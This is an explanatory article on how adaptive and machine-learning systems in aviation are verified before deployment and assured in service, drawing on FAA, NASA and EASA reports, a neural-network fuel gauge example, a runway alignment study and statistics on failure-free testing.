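# When an adaptive system adapts: what can be verified before deployment and what must be assured in service

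## What adaptation is and when in a system's life it can happen

An adaptive system changes its own behaviour in response to feedback on how well it is performing. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers have used adaptive control since at least the 1960s, in fields from industrial plants to missile guidance. A controller that retunes itself can cope with damage or weather that its designers did not foresee. Machine learning has made adaptation possible in image recognition, medical software and language models too. A developer can keep training a model after people have started to use it, or let it change while it runs.

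Adaptation creates a problem for safety approval because regulators approve aircraft, medical devices and machinery largely on evidence that the manufacturer gathers before anyone uses the product. If the product then changes, that evidence may no longer describe it. How much this matters depends on when the change happens and whether anybody can examine it before it takes effect.

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States' aviation regulator, sponsored Wilkinson and colleagues' 2016 study, which NASA's Langley Research Center began and the avionics manufacturer Honeywell finished. The NASA team surveyed machine learning and adaptive control. The Honeywell team then asked how far DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software, could cover an adaptive flight controller. The three Honeywell authors, Wilkinson,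 Lynch and Bharadwaj, had already examined related questions for NASA in *Final report, regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (2013). A notice at the front of the 2016 report states that it is not FAA policy, so an assessor can use its reasoning but cannot cite it as an accepted way of showing compliance. The report is also narrow in scope, because the Honeywell team found adaptive systems too varied to assess in general and worked through a single example. No commercial aircraft carried a controller of that type at the time.

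### The feedback loop

Wilkinson and colleagues call a system adaptive when its behaviour changes through "an active feedback process" towards a goal, while the system or its environment is changing. The environment may be physical, such as the weather or the structure of a damaged aircraft, or it may be the computer that runs the software. The four steps of the feedback loop are collect, analyse, decide and act.

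A flight controller with a reference model shows how the parts of an adaptive system work together. The reference model is software that computes how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's command. Sensors measure the actual response, and the software compares it with the ideal one. An adaptation algorithm uses the difference to adjust the controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error. The controller applies the new gains in its next cycle, and the sensors measure the aircraft's response again to show whether the change helped.

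Gain scheduling can look much like adaptation from the cockpit. Designers tune the controller at many flight conditions and store the resulting gains in a table. In flight, the software reads the speed and other conditions and looks up the matching gains. The controller's behaviour changes a good deal, but nothing measures how well it is performing. If the aircraft loses part of its tail, the software still uses the gains for an intact aircraft at that speed.

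Let θ stand for a controller's parameters. A gain schedule computes θ = g(s), where s is the measured flight condition and g is a table that the designers filled in beforehand. An adaptive controller computes something like θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + Δ(eₖ), where eₖ is the gap between actual and desired performance at step k and Δ is the rule for correcting it. A tester who returns a scheduled controller to the same speed and altitude will find the same parameters every time. With an adaptive controller she may find different ones, because they include the sum of all earlier corrections. This is why Wilkinson and colleagues warn that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history.

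Sources differ on whether gain scheduling counts as adaptation. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) described it as a partial form of adaptive flight control and reserved "truly adaptive" for controllers that use learning algorithms and identify the aircraft's dynamics on-line. No such controller had been deployed commercially at the time. The narrower definition works better for safety purposes because a gain schedule has a limited set of predetermined states, which engineers can verify with the ordinary methods of DO-178C. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their analysis for that reason.

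"Adaptive" and "nondeterministic" also describe different properties, although people often use the words interchangeably. Wilkinson and colleagues defined both words and then dropped them. A program with several threads can give different outputs for the same input without adapting at all, because its operations interleave differently from one run to the next. An adaptive algorithm can be deterministic, in that it always arrives at the same parameters when given the same history. An applicant who proves this has proved less than it may seem, because nobody knows in advance what history the system will meet in service.

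A fixed controller has to work acceptably across a range of conditions, so its designers make conservative assumptions and give up some performance at each point in the range. Adaptation recovers part of that loss but introduces failures that a fixed design cannot have. The algorithm may adjust to noise in the sensor signal instead of the real dynamics. It may also fail to converge, meaning that it does not settle on a stable, acceptable solution in the time available, even if it finds excellent gains later.

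### What approval before operation takes for granted

Conventional certification rests on the premise that a system's correct behaviour must be completely specified and verified before operation. Several authors state this in nearly the same words, including Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA. Wilkinson and colleagues add that behaviour must also be predicted beforehand. Specifying means writing down what the system should do, predicting means saying what this particular design will do in a given situation, and verifying means showing, by test or analysis, that the system meets the specification.

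Nobody can verify a system's behaviour in every conceivable condition, so an approval applies only to an operating domain. This is the set of stated conditions under which the system may work, such as a range of speeds, a class of patients or roads in daylight. The evidence behind the approval, however good, does not show how the system will behave outside that domain.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A standard such as DO-178C sets the objectives a developer must meet. In a safety case, the developer must explain why meeting them is enough and which assumptions the argument depends on. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, thought that standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and expected them to work less well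 where innovation outpaces experience. Adaptive systems belong to the second kind of field. The developer of an adaptive system can also use a safety case to record an assumption that no one can settle before release, and who will check it afterwards.

### Four timings

Adaptation can take place during design, during certification, between releases or while the system runs. Each timing damages a different part of the premise.

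During design, the developer uses a learning algorithm to set the system's parameters and then fixes them so that they no longer change in use. Regulators also call such a fixed system "learned", "locked" or "frozen". An early aviation example is a neural network that Goodrich and Barron Associates trained to work out the fuel level from tank sensors. A fixed system can still be verified before operation, but its specification is weaker. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives detailed requirements from general ones and can trace each piece of the design back to its reason. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) describes how training breaks those links, because the lowest level of requirement is now the learned algorithm itself, with perhaps thousands of weights that nobody can trace to anything higher up. The training data has to serve as part of the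 specification, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore set conditions for fixed designs, such as verifying them with data independent of the training data.

Adaptation during certification undermines verification because it changes the system being verified. If an assessor's tests expose a fault and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the earlier test results describe a model that is no longer up for approval, and retraining may have altered behaviour unrelated to the fault. The test data also becomes less useful. A held-out test set is data that the developer keeps out of training and uses only to judge the result. Once the developer has studied the model's failures on that set and trained against them, a good score on it means less than before.

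A batch update is a new version that the developer trains separately from the system in service and releases to it at a definite time. Each version can go through the same specification, prediction and verification as any other trained model before it enters service, but approval can no longer be assumed to happen only once. The FAA accepts that a designer may record data in service, train on it and deploy the result, provided each new version goes through safety assurance again. The agency concludes that the time assurance takes limits how often the developer can update. For example, a manufacturer that needs ten weeks to verify a release cannot update monthly, even if it retrains every month.

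In on-board adaptation, the system changes its own parameters while operating, so neither prediction nor verification can be complete beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues give two reasons. First, parameters are generally real numbers, so even a narrow range contains infinitely many values and no test campaign can cover them. Second, a tester can hardly say what output to expect, because the system's exact state has evolved through learning and nobody can observe it. The second is the harder obstacle, because conventional controllers also take real-valued inputs, and engineers handle those by analysing whole ranges at once. Specification can survive on-board adaptation fairly well, since a developer can still write down limits that the aircraft must never exceed, whatever values the parameters take.

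The FAA concludes that nobody can qualify each version of such a system and that assurance has to address the learning itself. One way to do this is to confine adaptation to a permitted parameter region, the set of parameter values for which the developer has shown that the system is safe. Wilkinson and colleagues ask for such limits in their example controller, and for the control error to converge.

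Another approach is to watch the system as it runs. A run-time monitor checks during operation whether a stated safety condition or assumption still holds. If it raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, which is a simpler, separately verified function. Rushby's slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, sketch one such arrangement, Lui Sha's Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft inside a protected envelope. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as long as the system is returning to a stable state, and if the value reaches a set limit, a certified controller takes over. Rushby thought that how to certify such an arrangement was "(sort of)" known. He was much more doubtful about damaged aircraft, to which the intact aircraft's envelope no longer applies.

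Instead of this fourfold division, Wilkinson and colleagues separate adaptation used only in development from adaptation in real-time operation, which they divide into continuous and periodic change. Their taxonomy also includes "off-board" adaptation, in which a ground facility computes new parameters and sends them to the aircraft. This has the elements of a batch update, but their life-cycle split has no separate category for batch updates.

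The finer division is most useful for the middle cases. A model that its developer retrains every month is fixed between releases. The twofold split would count this retraining as development, making it easy to overlook the work that must be repeated for each release. It would also count retraining during certification as development, although that retraining undermines evidence the assessor has already accepted. The boundaries are not sharp. Releasing new weights every hour after an automatic check is much like on-board adaptation, except for the location of the computer. A practical test is whether someone outside the learning process can examine the changed version, and reject it, before it affects anybody.

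### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. Learned AI is static in the operating environment. The developer trains it, and the resulting version goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI is dynamic in the operating environment because the learning mechanism is part of the system. Of the four timings, learned AI covers all those up to and including batch updates, and learning AI covers on-board adaptation.

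Machine-learning engineers often call the same pair "offline" and "online" learning. The FAA avoids those names because readers may take "online" to mean that the system learns while connected to the Internet. A flight controller can adapt on board without a network connection, and a model that answers queries over the Internet may have fixed weights. The agency wants the names to reflect whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts in operation, which is the property that matters for safety. Elsewhere, however, the FAA's roadmap still uses the terms "offline training" and "frequent offline updates".

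The FAA also uses this distinction to set priorities. It expects its existing performance-based regulations to suffice for learned AI, but not the guidance beneath them. In 2024 it judged that harmonised assurance methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years. It called methods for learning AI a lower priority, likely to stay in the discovery stage for more than three years, past the middle of 2027. It also said that learning systems might need new regulations, for instance on recurrent certification.

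The FAA signed Version I of the roadmap on 23 July 2024 and, according to the trade publication The Air Current, released it quietly at a meeting of specialists the next day. The agency calls it a living document, but no later version appears to have followed by October 2026, so the 2024 distinction remains its published position.

Work elsewhere supports the same conclusion. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, introduces "learning assurance" for the checks that a trained component needs on top of ordinary development assurance. For models trained on labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications that do not use machine learning in airborne items at its two highest assurance levels. That restriction applies even to models that do not adapt in flight. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine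 Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a final report in the US Department of Transportation's repository, still recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The work behind it ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so the report is poor evidence about later developments.

### Six questions for classifying a system

Labels such as "learning" or "adaptive" settle little on their own. An assessor learns more by asking:

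1. What changes: parameters, the structure of the model, stored data, or only the choice among settings that already exist?
2. Where does the change take place: on the product itself, or on the developer's or operator's computers?
3. What triggers it?
4. How often does it happen?
5. Within what bounds?
6. Who approves the change before it takes effect?

Most of these come from Wilkinson and colleagues, whose taxonomy sorts adaptive systems by what adapts, when and where it adapts, and how, with separate entries for bounded and unbounded adaptation and for continuous and triggered adaptation. It has no entry for approval. Approval is probably the most telling question for a regulator, since the safety of a change that nobody approves depends on what the developer showed earlier or what a monitor catches later.

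The answers for five illustrative systems look like this:

| System | What changes | Where | Trigger | How often | Bounds | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-scheduled autopilot | Which stored gains are in use | On board | Measured speed, altitude and the like | Throughout the flight | The table | The authority, once, for the whole table |
| Image classifier with fixed weights | Nothing after release | Nowhere | None | Never | Not applicable | The authority, once |
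| Model with monthly retraining | Potentially every weight | Developer's computers | The calendar | Twelve times a year | None, unless a plan sets them | The developer for each release; the authority where the rules require it |
| Adaptive flight controller | Control gains | On board | A failure, or the pilot's command | Rarely, but fast when it happens | A permitted parameter region | Nobody for the single change; the authority for the adaptation rule and the region |
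| Language-model agent with fixed weights and a growing memory | Stored notes that the model reads back | Operator's computers | The end of a task, or a user's message | Perhaps many times a day | Often only the size of the memory | Nobody, unless the operator reviews the notes |

The autopilot changes constantly but is not adaptive. The classifier adapted during design and has stopped, but the evidence for it can still become less valid. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training data. Drift is gradual change that makes earlier evidence less valid. It can occur in the inputs, in their relation to the right answer or in adapted parameters, so it can affect even a fixed system.

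The monthly model is weakest on bounds, because retraining can change any weight by any amount. The developer therefore has to set limits on the model's behaviour, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of patients. A predetermined change plan can set these limits early. It describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the authority approves it together with the original product.

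The adaptive flight controller in the table follows the example in Wilkinson and colleagues' report. The controller compares the aircraft's response with an expected one, but applies new gains only when triggered, for example by a pilot's command or an alarm from the aircraft's health-monitoring system. Otherwise, its configuration stays fixed. This makes it a milder case than a controller that adapts continuously, and conclusions about it do not necessarily apply to controllers of that kind.

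The agent is harder to classify. Its weights never change, so someone who looks only at the model's version number will class it as learned AI. Whether it is adaptive depends on what goes into its memory and how that affects what it does. A note of the user's postal address works more or less like an entry in a lookup table. But if the memory holds a note that yesterday's method failed, and the agent reads it before its next attempt and tries another method as a result, that completes the loop from collecting to acting. The agent is then an adaptive system by the definition above, and the assessor has to treat its memory as part of what is changing in service.

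## Verifying a system that adapts only during design

If the developer stops the learning algorithm before release, the design is fixed and earlier test results still describe the product in service. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore consider most of the safety concerns to be the same as for any other fixed design. They add five considerations, all drawn from one example, a neural network that measures fuel in flight. The developer should substantiate the training data, verify the result against independent data, account for behaviour across the whole input space, show that updating is disabled, and address the hazards that a conventional system in its place would have.

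### A neural network that measures fuel

Aircraft fuel tanks have awkward shapes, and their sensors do not respond in proportion to the fuel around them, so nobody can write a formula that turns the signals into a fuel quantity. Conventionally, engineers run a detailed computer model of the fuel system for many combinations of signals and store the resulting quantities in a table with one dimension per sensor. In flight, the software looks up the nearest entries and interpolates between them.

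The table needs a lot of memory. With five sensors and 20 stored values for each, it would have 3.2 million entries, and a sixth sensor would raise that to 64 million. It also treats the sensors as independent, although their signals tend to move together in a real tank. Software that used this correlation could measure the fuel more accurately.

Goodrich and Barron Associates replaced the table with a feedforward neural network, in which signals pass through layers of neurons and never loop back. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a curved function. The engineers took training examples from the same detailed model, pairing each set of signals with the right fuel level. The training algorithm, back-propagation, compared the network's output with that level and worked backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce the error.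 During training, the engineers checked progress against separate verification data. Once the error was acceptable across all inputs, they disabled the feedback and fixed the weights. The resulting formula was compact and needed far less computing than the table.

Good agreement with the data was not enough to verify the network, because a network built from curved functions can produce a bump between two test points, which the crew would see as a spurious fuel reading. The developers therefore added a mathematical analysis, which showed that the nonlinearities between test points were bounded and well behaved. Given this analysis, Wilkinson and colleagues thought the fixed network raised much the same operational concerns as the table.

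### Training data

The first consideration is that the training data should represent the intended behaviour completely and correctly.

How the developer shows that the answers are correct depends on where they came from. In the fuel example they came from a simulation, so the developer has to compare the simulation with a real tank, for instance by pumping in known quantities of fuel and tilting the tank to different angles. Where people or software labelled the data, the developer needs to show how often the labels are wrong. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA proposed that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, an AI tool that labels training images could go without qualification if people check every label, but not if they check only a sample.

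To show that a data set is complete, the developer has to divide the operating domain into parts and count the data points in each. For a fuel gauge, the domain might be divided by fuel level, pitch, roll and temperature. Combinations of these variables matter more than their individual ranges, because a data set can include many low fuel levels and many steep descents but no steep descent on low fuel.

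A gap in the training data usually shows up as errors that cluster in one part of the operating domain. An average over all the test data can hide them, so an assessor should ask for the error in each region. A fault in the simulation is harder to find. If the verification data comes from the same simulation, the network's output will match it despite the fault, and only measurements on a real tank will reveal the mistake.

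### Independent verification data

Verification data should show that the network has converged to an acceptable solution. The particular danger is overtraining, in which a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general pattern. The usual symptom is that the error on the training data keeps falling while the error on other data levels off or rises.

The developer can keep the test set independent of the training set by dividing the images by landing or by airport. A camera that takes one picture a second during a landing produces long runs of nearly identical images. If the developer divides them at random, close copies end up in both sets and the test score overstates the network's performance. A poor division becomes apparent when the network does well on the test set but much worse at the first new airport.

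Data that the developer uses to decide when to stop training also influences the result, even though no weights are fitted to it. The final evaluation therefore needs a third dataset, the held-out test set.

### Behaviour between the test points

Wilkinson and colleagues' third consideration is that nonlinear behaviour should not harm safety anywhere in the operational input space, including at inputs absent from both the training and verification data. They say the characteristic hazard of a fixed network is an unsafe response in an unverified region.

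Structural coverage, the usual measure of thorough software testing, is of little help here. It is the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have run. Cofer (2023), in slides for the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, objected that a neural network reaches 100% too easily. Its program consists largely of multiplications and additions, and a single input may run nearly all of them. Full coverage therefore leaves unintended behaviour undetected.

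Wilkinson and colleagues report the outcome of the fuel-gauge analysis without its mathematics, but a simple case shows how such an argument can work. Take one sensor and scale its signal x to run from 0 to 1. Let e(x) be the size of the error in the network's reading, as a fraction of a full tank. Suppose that tests at points 0.01 apart never find an error above 0.5%, and that the error cannot change by more than 2 units for each unit of x. No signal is further than 0.005 from a test point, so everywhere in the range

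e(x) ≤ 0.5% + 2 × 0.005 = 1.5%.

On a tank that holds 10,000 kg, the developer can claim an accuracy of 150 kg, although the tests alone suggested 50 kg. Doubling the number of test points would lower the 150 kg bound to 100 kg, or 1% of capacity.

This verification depends on the slope of the error never exceeding 2, which tests cannot establish. A spike in the error that fits between two test points does not appear in the results or in any slope the developer estimates from them. The developer has to derive the limit from the network's weights and the physics of the tank. Each layer of the network has a maximum factor by which it can amplify a change in its input, and multiplying these factors gives a limit for the whole network. The shape of the tank and the type of sensor limit how fast the true level can change with the signal. If the network's output changes by at most 1.2 per unit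 of signal and the true level by at most 0.8, the error changes by at most 2. The calculated limit for the network is often much higher than the fastest its output actually changes, and a higher limit requires many more test points.

An assessor can try to refute the bound by testing halfway between the existing points. One error above 1.5% would show a flaw in the argument. In service, a fuel reading that jumps while the engines burn fuel at a steady rate would suggest the same.

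The grid soon becomes too large to test as sensors are added. Five sensors at the same spacing need about 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, test points. The network may run fast enough for that, but each point also needs a correct answer to compare against. If the detailed model takes one second to produce each answer, the whole grid will take more than 300 years. The bound also gets worse, because the centre of a five-dimensional grid cell is about 0.011 from the nearest corner. The same slope, measured in any direction, gives a bound of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% in one dimension.

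Developers can skip some of this work because the sensor readings are related. In level flight, a tank cannot be full at one end and empty at the other, so most combinations of signals never occur when the sensors work. But a broken sensor can produce those combinations, and they belong to the operational input space if the gauge must work despite such a failure.

### Formal verification of a fixed network

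Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds across a whole region of inputs, rather than testing sampled points. The developer states the property, for example that the gauge never shows more than 15% when every sensor signal is in the range for a nearly empty tank. A solver then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, the developer has a concrete failure to examine. Otherwise, it either proves that none exists or runs out of time without establishing whether the property holds.

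Many modern networks use neurons that pass positive sums through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and once the solver has fixed the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula that the solver can check exactly. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so 32 neurons have about 4 billion and 300 have about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can handle networks too large for checking every combination, because they first work out which neurons cannot change state within the input region being checked, which rules out most combinations.

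For this reason, the largest network that can be verified depends on the range of inputs the proof must cover. A proof about tiny changes to one image can succeed on a fairly large network because most neurons stay in a known state. The third consideration calls for a proof over the whole operational input space, which leaves the state of many more neurons undetermined and is practical only for much smaller networks.

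Designers may discard much of a network's input to make the network easier to verify. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, used an existing network that finds an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway. Its creators wanted to evaluate it with Marabou, a verification tool, so they simplified the pictures to keep the network small. They cut out the sky and the aircraft's nose, resized each picture to 128 × 256 grey pixels, divided it into 128 boxes and kept one brightness value per box. This reduced the input from 32,768 numbers to 128, but a test grid with 100 values for each would still have 10²⁵⁶ points. The choice dates from about 2020, so it is weak evidence of what today's solvers can handle.

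A proof also covers only what the developer has been able to define mathematically. A developer can easily define a nearly empty tank as a range of signals, but nobody has a comparable definition, in pixels, of a picture that shows a runway in the rain.

### Disabled updates and ordinary hazards

The developer's fourth task is to show that the means of updating the network is disabled, so that the system cannot become adaptive by accident. The strongest evidence is that the released software contains no training code. If the code remains but a setting turns it off, the assessor has to consider what could change that setting. The developer can also keep the weights in memory that the software cannot write to, and compare their checksum with the approved value at every startup.

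Some updates happen outside the weights. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep running averages of the data passing through them. These averages should stop updating after training, but they continue to update if someone deploys the network in training mode. A sensor that recalibrates itself can also alter the network's inputs without changing any weights.

A replay test will catch most of these faults. The tester runs a recorded flight through the system, lets it operate for a long time and then runs the same recording again. In a feedforward network, any difference in the output means something has changed, but a network with internal feedback must start both runs from the same state for the comparison to be fair. In a fleet, the fault would make two aircraft with the same version number produce different outputs from the same recorded signals.

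The fifth consideration covers the hazards of any conventional system that does the same job. A fuel gauge can lose power or receive signals from a damaged wire, whatever software it runs. The standard evidence is a functional hazard assessment, in which engineers ask what happens if each function stops, and what happens if it goes wrong without anyone noticing. For a fuel gauge the second is usually worse, because the crew will check their other instruments if the display goes blank, but not if it shows a steady 40% when the tank is nearly empty.

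A neural network deserves extra attention because it returns a number for any input, even a nonsensical one. Testers should disconnect and short-circuit the sensors one at a time. If the gauge still shows a steady, plausible level with a sensor missing, the design has failed, however accurate it is with working sensors.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

The five considerations cover what a developer should show at the end, but not how to organise the work so that the evidence is ready by then. For that, EASA uses learning assurance, which came out of a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company, as Aviation Week reported at the time in *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA and Daedalean published the study in March 2020 as *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*.

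Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements through design to code, and the right side runs up through tests of each level against its counterpart. Learning assurance turns the V into a W by adding a second descent and climb in the middle. On the first descent, the developer sets requirements for the learned component and then for its data, collects and prepares the data, and trains the model. On the first climb, the developer checks the trained model while it is still on the computers that trained it. On the second descent, the developer converts the model into software or hardware for the aircraft. On the final climb, the developer verifies the converted version, confirms independently that the data and training were sound, and checks the component against the original requirements.

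The middle of the W is needed because converting a trained model can change its outputs. A developer may remove weights that seem unimportant, or store values with fewer digits to save memory. Storing the fuel gauge's output in eight bits can by itself add an error of about 0.2% of a full tank. A proof about the trained model does not automatically hold for the converted one, and a developer who tests only the trained model may not discover the difference until the system is in flight.

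Paul and colleagues ask for the same two checks, one after training and optimisation and another on the target computer or a suitable substitute. They believe these are enough when the rest of the safety argument is in place, and they do not require a separate analysis at every intermediate stage.

### Where the rules and standards stand

EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) summarised the proposal's scope as systems that learn from data, with or without labelled examples, and that assist people or work with them. A second proposal, planned at the time for 2026, would apply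 the general framework to individual fields of aviation regulation.

Neither step was complete in September 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal. EASA's guidance is further along than its rules. In June, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which adds more highly automated systems and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

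The industry standard is also late. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, is preparing one document under two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. In mid-2025, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the end of that year as the publication target. In slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee announced publication for June 2026. It had just received about 1,800 comments on a first ballot and planned a second for March. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) still counted ED-324 among the standards under development, and the current *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

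When it appears, the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service, and only up to design assurance level C. Aviation grades software from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where a failure could be catastrophic. SAE International and EUROCAE present both limits as caution about a new technology, and plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. A manufacturer that wants to use a fixed neural network for a level A function will therefore need another route to certification.

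### The runway alignment study

Paul and colleagues, mostly at GE Aerospace, tried out one such route in a July 2026 report on an imaginary system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. The team assigned the system to level A because a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a pilot can intervene. Like the 2016 study, the report is research and does not state FAA policy.

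The team organised its safety case around the Overarching Properties, three general properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing software standards. Intent means the written requirements capture what people want from the system. Correctness means the system meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means any part of the system that is not required has no unacceptable effect.

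For a neural network, Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can trace the weights to requirements and identify the surplus ones. The team therefore looked for harmful behaviour instead of surplus parts. Engineers identify every way the component could contribute to an accident and write a requirement against each. If they have covered them all, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm, whatever its purpose.

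In the hazard assessment, the team started with loss of steering and incorrect steering and traced these hazards to possible causes at the network level. Two examples were a wrong answer caused by slight distortion of the image and an input unlike the training data. To address the distortion, the team required training data with all known variations of that kind. A filter in front of the network blocks images unlike the training data.

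The network can also get an ordinary image wrong even though the filter accepts it. Machine-learning engineers expect this occasionally and would not call it a fault, but Paul and colleagues classified it as a failure condition if it could lead to a failure at a higher level. Because the network cannot detect its own mistake, the error has to be handled downstream. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

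This remedy works only if the units make different mistakes. If they learned from the same data, they may all misread a wet runway in the same way, and the flight management system will detect no disagreement. The report also concedes that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition. The argument for Innocuity depends on that proof, so it can be no stronger than the hazard assessment.

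The available test results show why a level A claim would be difficult. The images came from a flight simulator, with one type of aircraft on one runway and a camera on the right wing. The network's creators had trained four versions on images from one lighting condition each and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. The figures below are the prediction loss on test images, where lower is better:

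| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A network trained on daylight images performs very badly at night, and even the network trained on all the conditions does four to six times worse at night than by day. The night set had about as many images as the others, so a shortage of examples does not explain the gap. The dark images may hold less information, particularly after the reduction to 128 values. If so, more data of the same kind would not help much, and the developer would have to improve the camera or exclude night landings from the operating domain.

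The loss also combines the errors in position and angle into a single number. That is enough to rank the five networks, but a safety engineer needs to know how often the aircraft would be more than, say, three metres from where the network places it, which cannot be worked out from the table.

Paul and colleagues describe their results as promising and the argument as a foundation. They offer a structure for a safety case, but most of the evidence is still missing. They leave open, among other questions, how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test efficiently whether a data set is representative, and how to assign a failure probability to a network as engineers do for a sensor.

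### What a fixed design leaves open

A system whose weights are fixed before deployment can still have missing requirements. The runway study contains an example, probably unintended. Its sample requirements include computing the angle between the aircraft and the centre line but not the distance from the centre line, which the network also estimates, and they specify no accuracy for either. A network could meet these requirements and still steer an aircraft off the runway. Tests and proofs check behaviour against the written requirements, so more test data from the same developer will not expose such an omission. Pilots and safety engineers have to find it by asking what the system is for, preferably before training starts.

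Gaps in the data also remain, because the developer can count examples only by the attributes that someone recorded. If nobody recorded whether the runway had fresh rubber marks, a coverage table won't show that examples with them are missing.

A system with fixed weights is still vulnerable to drift. Paul and colleagues list sensor updates, recalibration and processor changes among the causes of unfamiliar inputs. A fuel gauge could have the same problem if airlines adopted a fuel with different electrical properties. Its readings would be wrong even though its weights matched their checksum and it passed every replay test.

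## Testing and retraining during certification

If a developer retrains a model after it fails a certification test, the earlier results still describe the old version. Their value as evidence about the new version depends on what they could establish about the old one.

### What failure-free hours show

Suppose that a single version of a system runs in conditions that stay the same. Let λ be its rate of dangerous failures per hour. If λ is constant and failures occur independently, the probability of running for N hours without one is

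P(no failure in N hours) = e^(−λN).

To find a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate λ, the assessor finds the rate at which N hours would pass without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/N = 2.996/N, or about 3/N. So 3,000 failure-free hours support a claim of less than one failure per 1,000 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to miles driven. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on safety architectures for autonomous cars, gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. This is the value of N at which 3/N equals the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

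In civil aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and demonstrating it by testing requires 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. The target is less extreme than it looks, because Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

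The rule also assumes that test conditions resemble service conditions and that somebody notices every failure. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) accepts constant-rate models for an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions, but notes that people expect a car's machine-learning core to improve during testing. The assumption that tests are independent is easier to drop, because *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives conservative bounds without it.

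### Why more testing does not reach 10⁻⁹

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways around this problem for NASA. Testing many copies at once would still take too long. If the target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, ten copies would run for about 114,000 years on average before one failed, and 10,000 copies for 114 years.

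A developer might instead fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, which is close to retraining after each failed test. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs per second. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them removes less risk.

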